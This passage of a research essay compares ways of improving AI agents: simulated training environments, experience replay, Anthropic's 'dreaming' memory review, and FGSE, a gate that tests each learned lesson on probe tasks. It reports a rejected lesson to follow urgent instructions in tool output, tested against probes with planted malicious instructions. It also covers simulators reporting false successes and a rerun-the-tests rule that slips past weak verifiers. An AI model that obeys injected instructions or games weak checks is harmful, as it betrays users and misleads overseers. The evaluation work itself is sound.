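| Imitation of recorded episodes | 20,000 | 33.3 | 67.2 | 6.3 |
| GRPO in the real environment | 80,000 | 64.4 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
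| GRPO in DreamGym | 0 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 11.7 |
| GRPO in DreamGym, then the real environment | 5,000 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 11.6 |
| PPO in the real environment | 80,000 | 64.1 | 67.0 | 6.3 |
| PPO in DreamGym | 0 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 11.8 |
| PPO in DreamGym, then the real environment | 5,000 | 67.9 | 67.4 | 12.7 |

On WebShop, agents trained only in DreamGym did nearly as well as agents trained in the real environment. Chen and colleagues also describe the ALFWorld results as on par, which seems generous. There, agents trained only in DreamGym scored 2 to 9 points lower than those trained in the real environment, for every model and both methods, and on average did no better than agents trained by imitation.

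Combining simulated and real training gives more impressive results. Agents that practiced in DreamGym and then trained on 5,000 real steps beat agents trained on 80,000 real steps in nine of the twelve comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld, and the three losses were small. This supports using simulation to prepare for real training more than to replace it.

The largest relative gains were on WebArena-Lite. The paper's text reports success rates above 30% for DreamGym there, but its results table shows 9.1% to 14.5%. The table does fit the abstract's claim of an improvement of over 30% relative to the alternatives. Training in the real environment was also badly hampered. Chen and colleagues could run only four sessions at a time and had to restart the servers by hand. Some episodes failed to run properly, and the benchmark's evaluator misjudged some tasks. The result is good evidence that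 simulation helps when real training barely works, but little evidence of how simulation compares with a real environment that works properly.

The zeros in the table also exclude the simulator's training data. Chen and colleagues trained the experience model on 3,600 recorded episodes for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena. At about ten steps per episode, that is roughly 36,000 to 52,000 real steps per environment. Some of the WebArena records came from the most successful agents on the public leaderboard, so DreamGym may have passed on some of their skill.

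Still, a simulator needs these records only once and can then train any number of agents. It may also need fewer of them, since on WebShop the agent's success rate exceeded 50% when the experience model had learned from only 10,000 real steps.

All three parts of the system contributed to its performance. The full system scored 63.9% on WebShop, compared with 59.2% without the replay buffer, 57.3% without generated tasks, and 55.8% without the experience model's explicit reasoning.

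### Two cases where simulation did better

Training with DreamGym alone mostly did slightly worse than real training where real training worked properly. Two other groups report that simulated practice did better than real practice.

The first is Simia-RL, which Li, Inan and colleagues built. It uses OpenAI's o4-mini to simulate the environment, without training a simulator. The prompt contains descriptions of the available tools, the format of their replies, one example episode and the history so far. When the agent finishes, o4-mini also decides whether the agent succeeded.

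The researchers tested Simia-RL on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work with programs such as Word, Excel, a calendar and email. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, first learned from 30,000 simulated episodes they had generated from 76 example tasks. It then trained by reinforcement learning on single-application tasks, either in the real software environment or in the simulated one. The tests used tasks with two or three applications.

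| Training of the agent | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated episodes only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning in simulation | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li, Inan and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the feedback. In a scheduling task, the real environment returned only a short, fixed error message. The simulated environment returned the reason for the error, which was that the proposed time overlapped with a lunch break. The agent then changed the time and eventually earned the reward.

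This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single example. It also suggests that o4-mini was teaching the agent as well as simulating the environment. On its own, o4-mini solves 86.3% of the two-application tasks and 70.9% of the three-application tasks, so its hints come from a model that is much better at office tasks than the agent. Giving the real environment equally helpful error messages could separate the two effects. The lead is also small. The published percentages fit test sets of about 51 and 55 tasks, which would make it a difference of two or three tasks in each.

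The second example, UI-Simulator by Wang, Yin and colleagues, generates training episodes for agents that use websites and phones. GPT-4o-mini simulates new screens in three stages. It predicts the general result of the agent's action, such as a page of search results for sneakers, then describes the contents in unstructured text, and then converts that description into a structured page. Fixed rules handle predictable actions such as scrolling.

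GPT-4o-mini also acts as a teacher, exploring these screens without an assigned task. At each stage it proposes a small goal, such as opening the account page, and pursues it before choosing the next. After the episode, the system writes a user instruction that the actions would have fulfilled. A smaller model then learns from the result.

On WebArena's 812 web tasks, this training raised the success rate of Llama-3-8B from 2.3% to 6.3%. An agent trained on a similar number of episodes, collected with the same procedure from the real test websites, reached only 4.3%. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, the agent scored 8.6% after training on simulated episodes and 4.7% after training on real ones. All of these scores are low, and the AndroidWorld gap amounts to four or five tasks.

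Wang, Yin and colleagues found that real sites often made it hard to collect useful episodes. A search might return nothing, which spoiled an episode about comparing two products, whereas the simulator could always produce two to compare. On real sites, the teacher also could not reach account pages without being logged in, and with only a few accounts, the settings pages all looked alike.

But an empty search result is accurate information about the site, while the simulated products are invented. Simulation here gives the agent practice at searching and comparing, without teaching it anything reliable about what the shop sells. This works when the test rewards general skill, and would work less well if success depended on the peculiarities of one site.

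### A thousand real episodes against a thousand simulated ones

In both cases, the simulated training may have benefited from other things, such as hints or easier access to pages. *From Word to World* includes a more controlled comparison. Li, Wang and colleagues had one agent produce 1,000 successful episodes in the real environment and 1,000 in their trained simulator. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate four sets of episodes: the 1,000 real, the 1,000 simulated, 500 of each, and all 2,000.

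In the laboratory game, simulated episodes were as good for training as real ones, and the full set of 2,000, which combined both, was better than either source alone. In WebShop, simulated episodes were also competitive with real ones, and the mixtures gave the most consistent gains. The full set's advantage may come from its size rather than from mixing, since it had twice as many episodes as either source. The set with 500 of each is a fairer test of whether the two kinds complement each other, because it is the same size as each single-source set.

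The simulator had been trained on GPT-4o's records, so Li, Wang and colleagues also used a different agent to produce the episodes. They wanted to reduce the risk that the simulator would merely reproduce episodes it had memorized. A simulated episode counted as a success if the simulator predicted one, so false successes could have entered the training set. If they did, they did not do enough harm to cancel the benefit.

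The experiment provides little evidence about whether simulation saves real data. The simulator had learned from 40,000 real episodes of the laboratory game and 70,000 of WebShop, so anyone who wanted only 1,000 training episodes could have taken them from those records. Simulation is worthwhile only if the simulator produces many more episodes than it learned from, or episodes of a kind missing from those records.

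### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 is a more direct test of whether simulated practice adds anything to a fixed set of records. The agent plays Minecraft, as Voyager does, but learns from images instead of using a language model to write programs. Its goal is to find diamonds, which takes experienced human players about 20 minutes.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier Dreamer agent, the first to collect diamonds without human examples or a designed sequence of easier tasks. That agent also used a world model, but it kept playing the real game and ran for 100 million steps.

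Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), removed real play from training altogether. An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarizes the procedure:

1. The world model learns from 2,500 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, together with the keys they pressed and their mouse movements. From these it learns to predict how the game responds to an action.
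2. A policy learns to imitate the recorded players.
3. The policy then practises inside the world model by reinforcement learning. A model trained on information that came with the recordings supplies the rewards.

Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds purely from recorded experience. It also substantially outperformed an earlier agent that OpenAI had trained on recorded play, while using a hundredth of the data. They claim only that some of its attempts end with a diamond.

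According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, practising inside a world model of the game made the agent more successful and more efficient than agents that only imitated the recorded players. The agent took no new actions in the game itself, so the gain came from practice in the model. DreamGym had a large advantage over imitation on WebShop but none on ALFWorld, so the benefit depends on the environment and the simulator.

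Minecraft is also a favourable case because its rules do not change while the agent trains and people had already recorded about 2,500 hours of varied play. Few business systems have nearly that many hours of recorded actions. *Reinforcement Learning* explains that the policy could do without real data in this last stage because the world model was expressive enough, and its recordings large and diverse enough, to make it accurate.

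### What advocates say simulation offers

Advocates of simulated experience make four main arguments. The first is that a language model can produce as many variations of tasks and pages as the agent needs, whereas a benchmark or a company's test system contains a limited set. Wang, Yin and colleagues tested whether this variety makes agents more robust by shuffling the layout of the test pages without changing their content. Their agent's WebArena score fell from 6.3% to 5.5%, while that of a similar agent trained on the real sites fell from 6.2% to 4.4%. But a simulator covers only the variations its language model tends to generate. When the researchers removed the small goals that guided the teacher, it kept choosing the same few page elements, and the agent trained on the results did worse.

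The safety argument for simulation is that an agent's mistakes there do no harm. Simulation can also help an agent that has finished training. In WebShop, an episode ends when the agent buys something, so a wrong purchase is final. Li, Wang and colleagues had agents simulate the purchase first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two checks per episode, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, and six other models gained between 1 and 6 points. More checks did not always help; with a limit of 50, GPT-4-turbo's success rate was only 25.6%.

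Simulation can also reduce the time and computation that training takes. Chen and colleagues report that training for WebArena in DreamGym took between a third and a fifth of the time and computing effort of real training. The saving depends on how much computation the simulator needs compared with the environment it replaces. Training Dreamer 4's models took between 256 and 1,024 of Google's specialized AI chips, and running a game as light as ALFWorld may well take less computation than running a language model that imitates it.

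The fourth argument is that simulated signals are cleaner. Real websites change, time out and return uninformative errors, and evaluators sometimes make mistakes. In DreamGym, the agent's success rate on WebShop rose faster at first and fluctuated less than in real training, which Chen and colleagues attribute to more consistent feedback. But feedback can be consistent and wrong, as when a simulated registry accepts the same version number every time. A simulator's trustworthiness therefore depends on how large its errors are and how they accumulate over an episode.

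Even when they trained an agent in simulation, all of these researchers ran the finished agent in the target environment to find out whether the training had worked. DreamGym's scores come from WebShop, ALFWorld and WebArena, not from the experience model. Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in Minecraft itself, and Sutton and Barto counted Dyna's steps in the maze. These target environments are themselves only test versions of shops, websites and offices, so the results measure how well an agent does on the benchmark, not how well it would do for a paying customer.

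A simulator can report success when an agent's actions would fail in the real environment. In *From Word to World*, GPT-4o-mini completed every task of a text adventure game according to the simulator, but only 69% of the attempts succeeded when Li, Wang and colleagues replayed its actions in the real game. An agent that trains itself in simulation therefore still needs some executed tasks with a reliable verifier, at least to find out whether it has improved.

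## The case for going back over records of past work

DreamGym's simulator needed tens of thousands of recorded real steps before it could train an agent. Some researchers and developers would rather extract more from such records before using a model to generate new ones. They argue that an agent learns only part of what it could from an episode, because it doesn't yet know what will matter later. In the invented software release, for example, the overlooked test failure became useful evidence only after the same test failed again.

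Some systems train again on old records without changing them, a practice more than thirty years old. Others have a language model read the records and write notes about them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers a version of this called "dreaming". The arguments for reusing unchanged records only partly apply to such notes.

### Experience replay

In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1992), Long-Ji Lin tested experience replay on agents that had to find food and avoid enemies in a small simulated world. The agent saves the state, action, reward and next state of each step as $(s,a,r,s')$. It then repeatedly applies its learning rule to saved steps as if they were new.

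An agent can learn more from the same record later because each update uses its current estimate of the next state's value. For example, an agent walks through squares A, B and C of a corridor to a goal with a reward of 1. It uses Dyna-Q's update rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and all its values start at zero. The first walk raises only the value of C, to 1, because the next squares still had values of zero when the agent left A and B. The agent can then update A and B by replay, without any more real steps. Replaying the walk in its original order raises B to 0.9, and a second replay raises A to 0.81. Replaying the steps backwards produces both values in one pass, which is why Lin recommended that order.

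Replay also counteracts forgetting. A neural network that trains only on its latest steps tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. DeepMind's DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the screen, therefore kept its last million steps and trained on small random samples of them. In *Human-level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Mnih and colleagues report a score of about 317 in Breakout with replay and about 10 without it.

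Random sampling wastes effort on steps that the agent already predicts well. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2015) favours steps whose results differed most from the agent's estimates, and this beat random sampling in 41 of 49 Atari games. But replaying some records more than others can distort the agent's picture of how often things happen, even if every record is accurate. For example, an agent that replays a rare accident a hundred times may come to treat it as common. The method therefore gives less weight to each update from a step that it replays often.

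Lin also pointed out that replay assumes the environment has not changed much, so an out-of-date log can teach the agent the wrong thing.

### Learning from failure with a different goal

Sarukkai and colleagues discarded failed episodes because it was hard to tell which steps had caused the failure. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski, Ray and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by identifying what the episode did achieve.

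One of its tests uses a row of $n$ switches, each on or off. The agent flips one switch at a time and has to reach a given target pattern. It receives a reward of 0 when the pattern matches the target and −1 otherwise. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent flipping switches at random will almost never reach the target.

Suppose the agent was aiming for pattern $g$ but ended at pattern $g'$. Hindsight replay keeps the original record and adds a copy with the goal changed to $g'$:

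$$(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1},g,r)\;\longrightarrow\;(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1},g',r'),\qquad r'=f(s_{t+1},g').$$

The function $f$ is the ordinary program that compares the switches with the target. Under the new goal, the last step earns the reward for success. The agent's policy takes the goal as an input, so what it learns about reaching $g'$ can help it reach other patterns. DQN alone solved this task only with up to 13 switches, but adding hindsight replay let it solve the task with 50.

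The relabelled record is still evidence about the environment because relabelling changes only the goal and the reward, not what the environment did. The probability of the next state, $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, depends on the switches and the action, and the switches work the same way whatever the agent's goal. The program also computes the reward correctly for any goal. In the software release, an agent that builds the archive but fails to upload it has produced a real example of how to build an archive, though not of how to upload one.

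This reasoning fails if the goal affects how the environment responds. A customer who asked for a refund and received a voucher will react differently from a customer who wanted a voucher. Relabelling the first conversation as a successful request for a voucher would therefore produce a record of an exchange that might never happen.

Relabeling can also mislead the agent when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a button on a shopping site gives a coupon one time in five. If the agent relabels only the lucky attempts as attempts to get a coupon, every record with that goal shows a success. The agent could conclude that the button always works, even though each press happened as recorded.

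There is often no function $f$ to compute the new reward for a language-model agent. UI-Simulator, for example, had a language model write an instruction that the finished actions would have fulfilled. Doing this with a real episode would leave the observations intact, but the claim that the agent succeeded would depend on the model's judgement.

### A replay store as a model

Dyna-Q's lookup table already suggested that replaying records and practising in a world model are closely related. In *When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), Hado van Hasselt, Matteo Hessel and John Aslanides develop this comparison, arguing that a store of past steps also works as a model because an agent can look up a state and an action it has tried and get back a reward and next state that really followed. Both this store and a parametric model, which has a fixed set of adjustable numbers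 (a neural network, for example), let an agent improve by computing for longer without collecting more data.

When an agent asks about something it has never tried, a neural network will produce an answer, which may be wrong, while a replay store will have no matching record. The store can be out of date or unrepresentative, but it contains only transitions that occurred.

Van Hasselt and colleagues expected replay to do at least as well as a learned model in the common case where the model only generates imaginary steps from states the agent has already visited. They tested this on Atari games with a limit of 100,000 real steps. Their replay agent, a version of the existing system Rainbow adjusted to make more updates per real step, did better overall than SimPLe, an agent that trained inside a learned model of the games. So part of the apparent benefit of imaginary steps may come from doing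 more computation per real step.

World models are still useful. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that an agent can also use a model to look ahead from its current situation before choosing an action, which is difficult to do with stored steps if the situation is new. EfficientZero (2021), which combined this kind of lookahead with replay, later did far better under the same limit.

Replay also doesn't prevent the agent from drawing false conclusions. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same steps. The agent that only received the records did considerably worse than the one collecting them.

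Learning only from records can go wrong because the update rule has to estimate the value of the best next action, and the candidates include actions that don't appear in the records. A neural network may greatly overestimate the value of some of these. An agent that acts for itself soon discovers such an error by trying the action, which an agent that only replays old steps can't do.

### From replayed steps to rewritten notes

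Language-model agents can use old records without any training. In *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (2025), Liu, Si, Narasimhan and colleagues have a model review past episodes and note how a website behaves and which methods were useful. The agent later retrieves the notes that seem relevant to its new task. This raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate on WebArena from 24.3% to 36.7%.

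This method is also called replay, but its agent reads a language model's account of past steps, whereas Lin's agent learned again from the original steps. The account can be much shorter than the original records and can connect events from different episodes, but it can also contain a claim that no episode supports. Van Hasselt and colleagues' argument that a replay store cannot invent transitions therefore applies to the original records but not to the account.

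Anthropic's dreaming works in a similar way. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), its May launch announcement, describes a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns and reorganizes the memory. It can combine sessions from several agents to find mistakes they keep making, working methods they converge on, and preferences that team members share.

According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, each run of Dreaming reads an existing memory store and, if the developer chooses, up to 100 past sessions. It removes duplicates and outdated entries and writes a new memory store, without changing the original store or the model's weights. A developer can therefore go back to the old store if the new one makes the agent worse.

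Developers can let dreaming update the memory automatically or review the changes before they take effect. A reviewer can easily spot a note that makes no sense, but a plausible false note is harder to catch without checking the sessions it came from.

Anthropic also reports that in tests by Harvey, a company that makes AI for legal work, agents' completion rate rose about sixfold with dreaming. The announcement doesn't give the rates, so the rise could have been from 2% to 12% or from 15% to 90%. It also doesn't specify what Harvey compared dreaming with, and an agent with ordinary memory would be much harder to outperform than one with no memory.

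Anthropic's *The components of agent memory*, published in November 2026, gives more detail. 박's summary for Korean software developers, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), lists four layers of memory. The lowest is the transcript, the original record of requests, actions and observations. Above it are notes the agent chose to write, then wiki pages that organize material by subject, and finally a short text the agent receives at the start of every session. Dreaming works across these layers, for example by checking a note against the transcript or adding a frequently needed fact to the opening text.

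### The misplaced building in Pokémon Red

Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes an Anthropic test that shows how going back over records of past work can correct an error. Claude was playing *Pokémon Red*, a video game in which the player travels between towns and wins battles to collect badges. It had a folder where it could write notes and read them later.

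To reach Cerulean City, the player has to cross the Mt. Moon caves from west to east. A player who steps off a ledge near the western entrance drops back onto the route leading to the mountain and can't climb straight back up. A Pokémon Center, where the player's creatures recover, is outside the same entrance.

Claude used this building as a landmark but wrote in its notes that the building was on the eastern side of the mountain. So whenever Claude left the building, it believed it had already crossed the caves. It fell from the same ledge three times, then walked back to the previous city, and never reached Cerulean City in that run.

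Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same folder of notes. The model compared them with the word-for-word log of the session, found that the building's recorded position was wrong, and corrected the note. With the corrected folder, Claude went straight back into the caves and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

The correction was possible because the log preserved observations that the note had left out. If Claude had kept only its notes, it would still have believed after rereading them that the building was in the east. An agent that summarizes its logs and then deletes them to save space can no longer find this kind of error.

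Both runs started from the same folder except for the correction, so the false note plausibly caused the trouble. But each version was run only once, and a language model can play differently each time from the same starting point. Running each version ten times would show how often the agent escapes with and without the correction.

Anthropic also compared how two of its models used their notes over about 10,000 steps of the game. According to Qubit, Sonnet 3.7, the older model, created 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. At one point it spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote ten files containing less than a twentieth as much text and won four badges. Anthropic attributes Fable 5's advantage to recording only what it would not see in the game again, such as strategies it had tried. Sonnet 3.7's notes about the changing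 state of the game soon went out of date.

Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that this comparison also used only one game per model. The models differ in much more than their note-taking. Fable 5 might have won more badges even with the older model's habits, so the comparison can't show how much the shorter notes helped.

### What the scores measure

Anthropic's numerical results come from tasks with more questions. In a database task from a benchmark called Continual Learning Bench, or CL-Bench, an agent answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer it receives the correct solution and can write notes for later. Every question starts a new session, so the agent keeps nothing except the files in its memory folder. 박 gives these average scores:

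| | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | about 0.82 | 0.833 | 0.838 |
| Without memory | 0.564 | 0.644 | 0.655 |

These are large gains, but the agent learned the right answer after every question. Its notes therefore came from executed episodes with a reliable check, which also count as evidence under the strict position. The comparison is also between memory and no memory, so it doesn't show how much dreaming adds to notes the agent wrote as it worked.

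杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, reports that the older Sonnet 4.6 wrote down untested guesses, while Opus 5 recorded confirmed rules, previous answers and warnings about traps in the task. Testing a guess on the next question before recording it as a rule is a small experiment that rereading alone can't replace.

Anthropic also tried requiring agents to record only failures, which reduced the benefit of memory, according to 杨. This may be because a list of failures rules out some approaches but doesn't preserve the ones that worked. The more advanced models did better when they were told only that they could take notes for later tasks and were left to choose what to record. This fits the claim that an agent should learn from both successes and failures, rather than from successes alone.

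The largest of these tests applied dreaming to about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Over 128 sessions, agents based on Opus 5 wrote and revised a wiki about the documents. Anthropic asked 25 questions and scored each answer against a list of criteria. As the wiki grew, the share of criteria that the model met using the wiki alone rose from 13% to 48%. The model met 53% by searching the documents without the wiki and 61% by using both, Qubit reports.

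The result supports using a wiki together with search, but the 8-point gain is uncertain because the test had only 25 questions. The test also used company documents rather than the agent's own episodes. It therefore shows that a model can usefully organize a large archive, which is related to but different from learning from past attempts.

Every dreaming run also uses computation, so an agent can't keep checking everything. Anthropic recommends checking notes more often if they are likely to go out of date or the agent uses them a lot. This resembles prioritized replay, except that the priority depends on a note's expected importance rather than a measured prediction error. 박 also mentions that the wiki gave no clear benefit on a task where finding a single document was usually enough.

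The software developer theahura, whose company had built a product on the idea that records of agents' sessions are valuable, reports less encouraging results in *Agentics* (2026). Letting agents search those records brought no benefit on software tasks if the agents had other sources of context. Automatically reviewing the records to improve that context also helped little unless a person took part.

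This is one company's experience, but it is compatible with Anthropic's explanation of the Pokémon results. In software work, the current code and its documentation contain much of what earlier sessions produced. An agent gains little from rereading the record of how it wrote a function if it can read the function. Old records are more useful when they contain something the agent can't find in its current environment, such as a failed approach that left no trace in the code.

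### Google's sleep phase

Anthropic compares dreaming to the way the human brain is thought to replay recent experiences during sleep. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni published in October 2026, uses the same comparison for a different purpose. They add a sleep phase to a language model's learning because they want the model to keep absorbing new facts and improving its reasoning after its original training, without catastrophic forgetting.

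How far to trust the result of such a phase depends partly on whether it replays real data or generates new data. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2025), a research paper, describes a design of this kind that does both in separate stages. During memory consolidation, the system uses replay to transfer what the model has recently picked up in its context into lasting weights. In a later stage, called dreaming, the model generates synthetic data and practises on it. If Google's framework follows this design, only the replay stage of its sleep phase fits the position that favours real records, and the dreaming stage is closer to learning from simulated experience.

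The word "dreaming" therefore refers to nearly opposite activities. In Anthropic's product, a model rereads real sessions and edits text files. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, a model trains on material it made up, and a developer can't undo that training by deleting a line from a file.

### The record is real but the lesson is new

The main objection to rewriting notes is that a lesson isn't real evidence just because it came from a real log. A language model selects some events, decides what they have in common and writes a sentence that was not in the log. It can make mistakes at each step, and a rewritten lesson can repeat an error from the note it was meant to replace. If the lesson goes into the text that every new session receives, any mistake in it also affects every later task.

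The Pokémon case was favourable because the false note was about a building's position, and the log contained enough information to correct it. Many lessons are about causes or about what the agent should do next time. For these, a log can be consistent with both a bad rule and a good one, as Monday's log was in the invented release.

Looking across many sessions doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a hundred agents share the habit of rerunning failed tests. Dreaming is meant to find working methods that agents converge on, so it could easily store this one as proven practice. All hundred records would be genuine, but the agents run on the same model and may share its mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgements.

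A supporter of dreaming can answer that people also write new sentences when they learn from records. A historian's explanation can be right even though it doesn't appear in the archive. Keeping the transcripts and noting which ones each lesson came from at least lets someone check that lesson later. But if the transcripts fit two explanations equally well, the agent has to try something new to choose between them.

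## The case for testing every lesson before adopting it

Some researchers would let an agent store a lesson only after the lesson has passed a test on fresh tasks, even when the transcripts leave no doubt about it. They treat every lesson as a hypothesis, whether the agent drew it from an executed episode, an old record or a simulation.

On this view, a lesson's effects matter more than its origin. In the invented software release, the rule "if a test fails, run the suite again" comes from a real log with a verified outcome, but it is still a bad rule. A simulator that gets many details of the registry wrong might still produce a good rule.

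The fullest version of this position is Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), which Tang and colleagues propose in a 2026 preprint. They draw their lessons from executed episodes with a verifier's result. But the test measures only a lesson's effect on the agent's scores, so it could also be applied to lessons from other sources.

### Why success on the original task is not enough

In their preliminary study, where many lessons helped on similar tasks but did harm on look-alikes, Tang and colleagues measured the effect of a lesson $u$ on a group of $n$ tasks $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ as

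$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(J_u(x_i)-J_0(x_i)\bigr).$$

Here $J_u(x_i)$ is the average score that a verifier gives the agent on task $x_i$ when the lesson is in its memory, and $J_0(x_i)$ is its average score without the lesson.

The researchers also had the agent store lessons one after another and tracked its score on a fixed set of tasks. Errors accumulated, especially when the agent chose lessons only because they improved its result on the episode they came from. Repeating the original task with the new lesson is the obvious check, but it can't show where else the lesson will apply. Tang and colleagues present these findings in charts and words, without stating how large the effects were.

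### How FGSE tests a lesson

FGSE requires each lesson to have four parts, $h=(c,b,e,v)$: a precondition, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and a verifier. One of the published examples concerns flight bookings:

- **Precondition:** the user asks for a round trip and gives the origin, destination and both dates.
- **Behaviour:** select "round trip" before searching, and fill in both dates.
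- **Expected effect:** the search contains both dates and the round-trip setting.
- **Verifier:** a program that checks the booking database.

The procedure then goes as follows:

1. After an episode, a language model proposes up to three lessons in this format.
2. The system gives the agent one of the lessons temporarily, without saving it.
3. The agent attempts 40 test tasks, or probes, with the lesson and without it.
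4. The system computes the lesson's benefit and two kinds of harm.
5. It stores the lesson, narrows its precondition and tests it again, or rejects it.

Eight probes are target probes $\mathcal{T}$, where the lesson should help. Another 16 are regression probes $\mathcal{R}$, archived tasks that the agent already solves. The remaining 16 are falsification probes $\mathcal{F}$, which the system selects because the lesson is likely to fail on them. Some of these barely meet the lesson's precondition or narrowly miss it, and others are decoys that resemble the target tasks but need different behaviour. The system takes probes from old tasks, altered versions of the original episode and a language model's suggestions, but admits only those that the verifier can score reliably.

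If $\Delta_h(x)$ is the change in score on probe $x$, the three statistics are

$$\hat G=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{T}}\Delta_h(x),\qquad \hat D_{\text{reg}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{R}}\max(0,-\Delta_h(x)),$$

and $\hat P_{\text{fail}}$, the share of falsification probes on which the score drops or the expected effect doesn't occur. The system stores the lesson if

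$$\hat G\ge 0.03,\qquad \hat P_{\text{fail}}\le 0.05,\qquad \hat D_{\text{reg}}\le 0.01.$$

If the lesson helps enough but fails in cases that a narrower precondition would exclude, the system narrows the precondition once and repeats the test. It also monitors stored lessons and stops retrieving any that too often fail to have their expected effect.

Suppose the release agent submits the lesson "if a test fails, run the suite again". Rerunning helps on target probes where a network fault caused the failure. On a falsification probe with a real bug in the date code, the suite passes when the agent reruns it after midnight, so the agent releases the package with the bug. FGSE can be no better than its verifiers, because the lesson fails this probe if the verifier checks the dates in the released package but passes if it checks only that the registry accepted the upload.

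Tang and colleagues describe how the system repaired a lesson that told the agent to edit an existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned rescheduling. The original lesson raised the score on target probes by 10.4 points but failed 3 of the 16 falsification probes, because the agent also edited events when the user wanted a second event or a cancellation. The system then restricted the lesson to requests to change an event's time when the calendar contained exactly one matching event. The revised lesson raised the score by 7.6 points and failed none of the falsification probes, and the system stored it.

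Another lesson was to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. It improved results on several target probes but failed 5 of the 16 falsification probes, some of which contained planted malicious instructions. No narrower precondition separated the cases where it helped from those where it failed, so the system rejected the lesson.

### What the gate kept out

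In one run, FGSE stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. Another 101 helped enough on the target probes, but the system rejected them for the harm they did, as they failed 22.8% of their falsification probes on average. A rule based only on improvement would have stored these too, making roughly half of its lessons unsafe.

The next table shows the percentage of tasks solved by FGSE and by the best competing method that used the same language model. ACE maintains a growing playbook of advice, Contextual Experience Replay writes notes about past episodes, and A-Mem organizes an agent's memories. AppWorld tests agents on everyday tasks across several apps.

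| Model | Method | WebArena | AppWorld | Tau-Bench, retail | Tau-Bench, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | ACE | 26.4 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | FGSE | 39.8 | 78.8 | 72.4 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4o | Contextual Experience Replay | 36.7 | 44.3 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4o | FGSE | 39.2 | 76.6 | 71.6 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | A-Mem | 14.9 | 30.4 | 54.4 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | FGSE | 38.6 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 47.8 |

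FGSE leads everywhere, but by only 2.5 points over Contextual Experience Replay on WebArena, the benchmark for which that method's own authors reported results.

Tang and colleagues also removed or replaced one part of FGSE at a time, using DeepSeek-V3.1. A stored lesson is "harmful" here if it lowers the agent's score on held-out tasks.

| Version | Harmful share of stored lessons | Failures on falsification probes | WebArena |
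|---|---|---|---|
| Full FGSE | 3.6% | 5.0% | 39.8% |
| Without falsification probes | 10.6% | 18.6% | 37.4% |
| Without regression probes | 8.1% | 8.9% | 38.2% |
| Without target probes | 8.2% | 11.9% | 36.8% |
| Free-form lessons instead of four parts | 11.3% | 16.7% | 35.6% |
| Without narrowing | 4.4% | 6.4% | 37.1% |
| Without later monitoring | 6.5% | 7.4% | 39.0% |
| A language model as judge instead of verifiers | 9.4% | 13.8% | 36.7% |

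Without falsification probes, the share of harmful lessons nearly triples, but the WebArena score falls by only 2.4 points. An ordinary benchmark therefore detects bad lessons poorly, presumably because it contains few of the look-alike cases where they do damage. The four-part format matters about as much as the probes, probably because it is hard to tell where a lesson should apply without a stated precondition.

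In the ablations, every reduced version still beats ACE on WebArena by at least 9 points. The remaining parts may compensate for the one removed, but some of the full version's lead over ACE could also come from differences between the agents that have nothing to do with testing lessons.

### What 16 clean passes prove

With 16 falsification probes, one failure is a rate of 6.25%, so a lesson must pass every probe to stay within the 5% limit. If all 104 stored lessons had done so, their average failure rate would be zero, but Tang and colleagues report 1.28%. They may have used more probes in that run or measured the rate separately.

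A perfect result on 16 probes is also weak evidence. If a lesson fails on a fraction $p$ of look-alike cases, it passes 16 randomly chosen ones with probability $(1-p)^{16}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/16}\approx 0.17.$$

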